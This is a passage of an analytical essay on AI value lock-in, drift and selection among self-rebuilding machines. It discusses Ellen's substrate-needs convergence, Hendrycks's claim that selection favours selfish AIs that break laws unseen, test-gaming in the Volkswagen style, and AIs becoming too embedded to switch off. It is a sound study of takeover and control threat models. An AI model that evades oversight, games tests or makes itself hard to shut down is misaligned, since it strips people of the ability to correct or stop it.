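This institution would also escape selection, because it would have no rivals and almost no copying errors among its machines. It might meet an alien civilisation as strong as itself, but probably not for billions of years. Because the plan relies on the absence of rivals, it gives no reason to think that a civilisation with many independent powers could escape selection in the same way, unless they all bound themselves by treaty.

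MacAskill thinks powers with different values might coexist indefinitely. Two countries could build their armies and police forces to obey a joint agreement, if each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to confirm that they would comply. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that no power could conquer another. Each would then keep its share of the world, or of the stars, indefinitely, without having to win wars to preserve its values. Powers could still compete without fighting, though, and faster growth into unclaimed space would favour some values over others.

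Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning AGIs and preventing drift, and admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology and would then have little left to learn.

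### From ten years to a million

An institution can become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can at first secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, seventeen periods cover more than a million years.

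The leaders' chance of success depends on how the risk of failure changes from one extension to the next. If each extension has a 10 per cent chance of failing, all seventeen succeed only 17 per cent of the time. If the first has a 10 per cent chance of failing and each later one has half the risk of the one before, all seventeen succeed about 81 per cent of the time. A human institution that faces the same risk in every generation does not benefit from this decline. The argument thus assumes that the leaders learn to hold on to power faster than the lengthening periods bring new dangers, which no government has yet managed for long.

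New technology might also remove some of the usual causes of change. Rulers have always died and been replaced by people with other ideas, but AIs need not age, and medicine might let human rulers live much longer. Parents and governments may also be able to choose the values of the people and AIs that succeed them. MacAskill points out that this could end moral progress even without a dictator, if progress depends on new generations growing up free to disagree.

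MacAskill guesses, without a calculation, that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude from this that people can influence the distant future through the values and institutions that become locked in, as well as by preventing catastrophes.

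### Perfect correction preserves mistakes

If the founders store a mistaken value, the error correction that prevents drift will also preserve the mistake, and can make it irreversible. Past tyrannies changed when the tyrant died. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, observes that each succession in North Korea brought a leader with a different personality, health and competence, despite the regime's efforts at continuity. A digital ruler would not introduce this variation.

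The founders could make serious errors in the values they store. Given the same technology, English legislators in 1850 could have stored a thousand copies of the law that gave husbands control of their wives' property, and assigned incorruptible machines to enforce it. Most of them would have thought this protected the family.

To prevent such outcomes, Formation Research suggests weakening a digital ruler's error correction. Engineers could add random noise to its weights, build it to deteriorate, or restart it at regular intervals. The group concedes that noise would make an AI worse at everything, including useful tasks such as driving, when the aim is only to make it worse at controlling people. Noise also has no tendency to improve values, since it could dislodge a just law as easily as a cruel one. A ruler able to modify its own design could also remove these defects.

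Restarting is an odd remedy, because *AGI and Lock-in* recommends the same operation for making values permanent. The effect depends on who controls the restart. An institution that restarts its own officials from the founders' copy returns them to the founders' values, including any mistakes. If outsiders control the restart, they can install something else while the ruler is briefly out of power. A fixed term of office works in much the same way, and Forethought's *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping options open.

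### Protecting a way to change

A better way to deal with preserved mistakes is to lock in a procedure for revising values and leave the values themselves open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill likewise thinks the values that could persist include some that specify how they should be revised.

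Such a procedure does let change back in, and a simple model shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose the institution reviews one value every century. If the value is mistaken, the review corrects it with probability a. If the value is sound, the review spoils it with probability b. After many reviews, the value is sound for a share of the time equal to

a/(a + b)

| Chance of correcting a mistaken value | Chance of spoiling a sound one | Share of time the value is sound |
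|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If the founders had an 80 per cent chance of being right, freezing their choice keeps that chance at 80 per cent for ever. Revision does better in the long run only if a review is more than four times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a sound value. If the founders were 99 per cent likely to be right, a review would have to be more than 99 times as likely to do so. It therefore makes sense to make some values much harder to revise than others.

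The founders' original choice does not appear in the formula, because enough reviews erase its influence. People who want their own values to last will dislike this, but those who want good values to last may accept it, since the next review can correct an error introduced by the last. At a correction rate of 5 per cent, a mistake lasts 20 centuries on average. That is a terrible delay for anyone living under it, but the mistake can still be reversed.

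However, no one can determine a and b from the institution's records. *AGI and Lock-in* lists as a warning sign of drift that an AI endorses something less informed versions of itself strongly reject, but real moral progress produces the same sign. A judge from 1850, restored from storage in 1882 and asked about the property rights of wives, might have reported that the judges of 1882 had been corrupted. An institution that resets its officials whenever this sign appears will prevent learning as well as drift.

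An institution can partly check a verdict by repeating the debate under different conditions. If a hundred copies of the AI hear the same arguments in different orders and reach the same verdict, the verdict does not depend on the order. If they split, the outcome depends on chance, and the institution can postpone its decision. Agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is true, because all hundred copies may have the same flaw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that institutions which reflect deeply might reach similar values wherever they started, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. If so, revising the founding values would erase the differences between founders without any loss. Nobody knows whether reflection converges in this way.

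The review procedure also needs protection, because if one review abolishes all later reviews, none will remain to reverse that decision. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of this at each review, the procedure has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per review must fall to about one in a million. That level of protection requires the same resets, supervisors and loyalty tests as protecting a fixed moral code, so the problem of lock-in now applies to the procedure.

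The problem returns in a milder form, because a short procedural rule is easier to check than a set of moral values. The institution's guardians can check the records to see whether it held a vote last year, but keeping the vote meaningful is harder. An institution that can manufacture digital citizens, or choose the values of the next generation, could hold every election on time and never lose one. Its guardians would have to judge who counts as a voter and whether anyone has shaped the electorate to produce a result, and these judgements can drift while the written rule stays the same.

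An institution that revises its values should therefore also keep every version it discards, so that a later generation could compare them and restore one. Finnveden estimates that the storage would cost little. All of this depends on machines that keep running, repairing and replacing themselves as designed, which Remmelt Ellen argues they cannot do indefinitely.

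## Machine populations that rebuild their own parts

Ellen developed this argument with his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, and calls the process it describes substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material a system is made of. The argument concerns a fully autonomous AI, one that could run its own mines, chip factories and power stations and keep going after every human had died.

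In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, the better-known worry that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and resist being switched off, because both would help it succeed. Instrumental convergence comes from the AI's own planning. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection among its components, so it could happen to an AI that had never planned anything harmful. The argument has seven steps:

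1. A fully autonomous AI's parts wear out, so its existing parts must build and install replacements.
2. The parts vary, because no factory makes two exactly alike. The code varies too, because the AI keeps learning.
3. Some variants do more than others to keep themselves in existence. They last longer, help the machinery around them to last, or cause more copies of themselves. These variants become more common.
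4. To keep its original aims, the AI needs a controller that notices when a variant has harmful effects and corrects it.
5. The controller consists of components too, and it can model only a small share of the effects that all the components have on the world.
6. Variants whose harmful effects the controller misses therefore accumulate.
7. Machines can thrive in conditions that would kill people, so the accumulated changes eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

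Suppose an AI's job is to keep a valley fit to live in, and its factories make two kinds of cooling pump. One kind lasts eleven years instead of ten but draws slightly more river water. The factories make more of that kind because it is more reliable, and the river shrinks a little each decade. Nobody chose to shrink the river, and the AI's written goal has not changed.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, concludes that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem could be compatible with biological life, even in principle, and that the only safe course is not to build one.

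Ellen considers more kinds of change than the random copying errors in Yudkowsky's nanodevices. He counts any stable arrangement in the hardware as code, including microscopic differences between chips. Learning also constantly adds new code, which can spread between existing machines within a generation. Encrypting a blueprint would not prevent such changes. Ellen adds that anyone who denies that selection would occur must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever gains an advantage. He is right that that assumption is implausible, but this shows only that some selection would occur, not that it would overwhelm correction.

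### Errors that no stored copy reveals

If a cosmic ray flips a bit, a machine can find the error by comparing the bit with a stored copy. Ellen accepts that this works very reliably, but objects that code can also cause harm when it matches its stored copy exactly.

He gives the example of a program that checks its output against a list of forbidden words. If the list includes "kill", the program cannot distinguish a sentence about a murder from one about the film *Kill Bill* or a vote to kill a bill in parliament. The error depends on context, so it cannot be found by checking each word separately. In a whole machine economy, mines, factories and power stations may together cause harm even if each meets its specification.

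Chlorofluorocarbons caused harm of this kind. Refrigerator makers adopted them from about 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. No inspector could have found this fault by comparing a refrigerator with its blueprint. But scientists could measure ozone once they knew it mattered, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Ellen is therefore right that a harmful interaction may have no reference in advance, but people can sometimes create one later.

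They also had a strong reason to act, since ozone loss threatened them. A contributor to the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* points out that a self-sufficient AI would lack this reason, because the trap it might fall into would kill humans and leave the machines running. It would correct the harm only if it still cared about people and still measured the right things.

### How much a controller has to model

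A controller has to measure the world, model it, predict what will happen, compare the prediction with its aims and then act. Ellen argues that predicting the effects of one component takes many components, each of which has effects of its own, so making the controller more intelligent adds more effects than it lets the controller predict. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and more than 10³⁰⁰ possible combinations of parts.

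Designers can reduce these numbers by limiting which parts interact. If they divide the 1,000 parts into 100 sealed groups of ten and connect the groups through one standard link each, only 9,450 pairs remain, counting pairs of groups as well as pairs of parts. A controller can also correct the important effects without predicting every one. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling draughts, sunlight or open doors.

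Ellen's best answer is that selection favours variants whose effects the controller does not measure. If the controller in the valley monitors the river's level, variants that lower it disappear, but variants that slowly poison the water can still spread. Each new measurement closes one gap and leaves others. How much damage gets through depends on how many harmful gaps exist and how quickly the controller finds them. The number of possible interactions does not determine either.

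Will Petillo summarised the theory with Ellen's help in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without taking a side on whether it is true. His fifth premise is that keeping an AI's aims safe from selection takes more control than any system can have. Several readers identified this as the crux. One asked for the proof and was given an informal summary, along with the explanation that readers would have to understand the premises before a formal proof could help them. The premise may be true, but so far it has only been asserted.

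Another reader objected that small errors need not compound, since engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups and running them well within their limits. A defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, even though Boeing and its regulator had tightened their controls after two fatal crashes. He or she argued that failures happen wherever nobody thought to look, and that an AI which keeps learning will always have such places. But the airliner landed safely, and airlines then inspected similar aircraft for the same fault, so the incident shows that control is imperfect without showing that failures accumulate. Ellen grants that backups work well in aviation, but replies that an aircraft's code does not constantly change.

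### What corrects the corrector

If a controller corrects the machines, something else must correct the controller, and so on, which Ellen calls an infinite regress. One of his readers answers that redundant copies of the controller could check one another, turning the chain into a loop. Toom's rule works this way, since every cell helps to correct others and none is the final authority.

Error correction does not have to be perfect. If parts last five years and each replacement cycle produces one potentially fatal fault, a million years would produce 200,000 such faults. For a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, the controllers can miss no more than about one fault in 20 million. Eight independent controllers that each miss one fault in ten would together miss only one in 100 million, but copies of one design would share many failures, as institutions run by similar people do.

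Toom's rule never changes, but a controller that oversees a learning machine must learn about new parts and new code. Each update deliberately changes every copy, so their agreement afterwards proves only that they all received it. Judging whether the update was an improvement requires some other test. Mutual checking therefore stops the regress for stored information and for a controller whose job never changes, but not for one whose job keeps growing.

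The same reader proposes making the controller a permanent core and letting it direct simpler machines that have no autonomy. This would work for as long as the core could understand the machines it directed.

### Whether one machine is a population

Several readers object that selection needs a population, and a single AI in charge of the world would have no competitors. Ellen replies that the AI is itself a population of nested parts, which differ and get replaced at different rates. Arthur's work on cumulative selection supports this reply, because the Pando aspen grove adapts to its ground without any rival groves.

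Cells in an animal's body also vary and multiply, and sometimes one lineage escapes control and becomes a cancer. A contributor to a discussion of the theory lists the reasons cancer has not destroyed humanity. Most cells do not become cancerous, the immune system attacks many that do, and medicine helps with some of the rest. When all this fails, one patient dies, and the cancer almost never spreads to anyone else. A single world-spanning AI would lack this last protection. Several independent AIs would have it, but they would compete with one another, so selection would act on them instead.

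An animal's body also suggests a way to weaken selection among parts. A skin cell that divides unusually fast passes no genes to the animal's offspring, because only eggs and sperm do. Factories could likewise build every replacement from a central specification and never copy a part already in service. A pump with a lucky defect might then last longer than its neighbours, but its replacement would not inherit the defect. Selection could still act on the specification and the factories' tools, but these are far fewer than the pumps and easier to inspect.

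Ellen also says that hardware is fragile because its parts depend rigidly on one another, so one broken transistor can disable a circuit. A reader responds that this is a feature of present designs, and that an AI could choose slower chips with more spare circuits and keep its complete code in every unit, much as nearly every cell in a body contains the whole genome. Ellen replies that a system constrained tightly enough to be predictable could not adapt well enough to survive unaided. The reader accepts that the trade-off exists but asks where it begins to matter, which Ellen does not say.

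### The missing calculation

Even if selection never stops, it may be too slow to matter. One reader expects selection within a careful superintelligence to be too weak to have measurable effects before the sun dies.

Ellen estimates that human extinction would take a few hundred years at most, but he has not calculated a rate of selection and says that doing so is beyond his expertise. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through the question at a workshop but spent the time on other discussions. A different trend, the growth in energy use, lends support to Ellen's figure. Energy use has grown roughly exponentially for about a thousand years, and if it continued to do so, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead within 400 years. But this forecast would apply equally to a civilisation whose values never changed, and an AI that kept its energy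 use constant would avoid that outcome.

A simple model shows how much the missing rate matters. Suppose a new variant begins as one copy in a trillion and leaves slightly more copies than its rivals in each replacement cycle. If nothing interferes, it makes up half the population after the following times:

| Advantage per cycle | Hardware replaced every five years | Code recopied every hour |
|---|---|---|
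| 10% | 1,450 years | 12 days |
| 1% | 13,900 years | 116 days |
| 0.01% | 1.4 million years | 32 years |
| 0.0001% | 138 million years | 3,200 years |

The answer ranges from less than two weeks to far longer than humans have existed, and nobody has measured which row is realistic. Correction changes the picture again. If an advantage is s and inspectors remove a share c of the variant's copies in each cycle, the variant spreads only if

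(1 + s)(1 − c) > 1

Inspectors who remove 1 per cent of the copies per cycle would therefore stop every variant in the last three rows, provided they could recognise it. Otherwise, c is zero and the table applies.

A proper calculation would need to include how often heritable variants arise, what share of them gain an advantage at people's expense, and how faithfully replacements inherit them. It would also need the share that escapes inspection, how long the rest go unnoticed, and how much change would be irreversible. Finally, it would have to account for chance, which eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. In standard models, a variant with an advantage of 0.01 per cent becomes established only about once in every 5,000 times it arises.

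The most important quantity may be how fast the inspectors themselves decline. Ellen argues that machinery which protects humans is a burden on the AI, so selection will remove it, as it would remove an immune system that attacked healthy gut bacteria. Something as simple as a broken stop switch could eliminate such a safeguard. The calculation would have to compare how fast safeguards disappear with how fast the remaining ones can restore them.

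Advantages also change with circumstances. Ellen points out that one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease, and that the protection is of little use where there is no malaria. He uses this to criticise Yudkowsky for assuming a constant advantage. But it also weakens his own case, because a variant that has an advantage in one decade and not in the next accumulates more slowly than one with a steady advantage.

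A reader suggests that an AI which cared about people and foresaw its own drift would shut itself down. People could instead rebuild the whole system from protected designs every thousand years if harmful drift took at least 10,000 years, but this would not work if it took a month.

### Selfish or domesticated

Ellen's argument is meant to apply even to an AI with no rivals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from a world with many AIs, built by competing companies and armies. These AIs already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differing rates of spread.

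Hendrycks argues that selection will then favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at humans' expense, whether or not they intend to. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies copy it. Like Bostrom, Hendrycks fears that competition will wear away every value that does not help an AI spread. He calls this "fitness convergence" and thinks it could happen once AIs can edit their own values.

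He thinks some evolution is certain, but how intense it will be is still open. He expects intense selection if AIs change quickly, differ widely and face strong competition. Unlike Ellen, he believes that people can escape this selection, and he urges companies and governments to cooperate closely enough to remove the competition. His argument therefore supports the claim that selection is inescapable only where that cooperation fails.

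The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have let friendly dogs reproduce and killed or sterilised many that bit people, so selection has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI is still domesticated. GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. AI systems have since taken on much of the work of building their successors, but companies still decide which systems to train and release.

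Hendrycks had anticipated this reply, arguing that companies under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a technology safer, as it did for airliners, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand, but note that breeders tamed animals without knowing any genetics.

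The comparison is weakest where bad behaviour is harder to see than a dog bite or an airliner crash. Hendrycks gives the counterexample of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The case shows that selection by testing can reward whatever passes the test, although people wrote this software deliberately and the deception did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich think that a gradual increase in selfishness over many generations of AI would provoke developers to select against it, which is reasonable if developers can detect the early stages.

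Domestication does not guarantee safety, since an army could breed AIs to kill. It can also be incomplete. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine* that cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. However, cattle inherited that instinct from wild ancestors, which AIs do not have.

### How Darwinian the process would be

Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Empires grow and conquer one another, but they do not have recognisable offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate. Both meet some minimal definition of selection, yet neither evolves as bacteria do. The table applies the framework, with two dimensions that Boudry and Friederich stress, the route of inheritance and the choice of survivors, to machines that rebuild their own parts:

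| Dimension | Most Darwinian form | Self-rebuilding machines |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Plentiful and undirected | Mostly deliberate redesign, plus wear and factory differences |
| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect | Nearly perfect for software, lower for hardware |
| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Depends on the design, since encryption makes most changes fatal |
| Cause of success | The variant's own features | Partly its location and the parts around it |
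| Specialised reproduction | Separate reproductive cells | Possible, if factories work from a central specification |
| Route of inheritance | From parent to offspring | Often sideways between existing machines |
| Choice of survivors | Blind | Guided where the controller can see effects, blind elsewhere |

Designers have considerable freedom to make the process less Darwinian on most dimensions, but the effect of sideways copying is harder to judge. Boudry and Friederich think it weakens selection by mixing lines of descent, while Ellen thinks it speeds selection up. Both can be right, because machines that constantly exchange code hardly form separate lineages, but a piece of code that is easily copied can form its own lineage, as a virus does.

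Boudry and Friederich care most about how survivors are chosen. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would become dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. But they doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its evolution to blind selection when it could plan it, and they argue that it would domesticate itself instead.

Ellen would reply that no planner can see all the effects of its own parts, so some blind selection always remains. The disagreement is then about how much remains, which people could begin to measure. An automated factory that made many of its own components could record which variants its controller had ordered and which had become common without being ordered. A few decades of such records would provide the first real figures for Ellen's missing calculation, though they would not settle what happens in a million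 years.

No machine population can yet sustain itself without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep growing its own population after every human had died. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Until AI can do this, people can refuse to supply chips, power or repairs to machines whose aims have drifted. But Hendrycks warns that an AI is more likely to survive if switching it off would disrupt everything around it, so people may become unwilling to refuse long before the machines can do without them.
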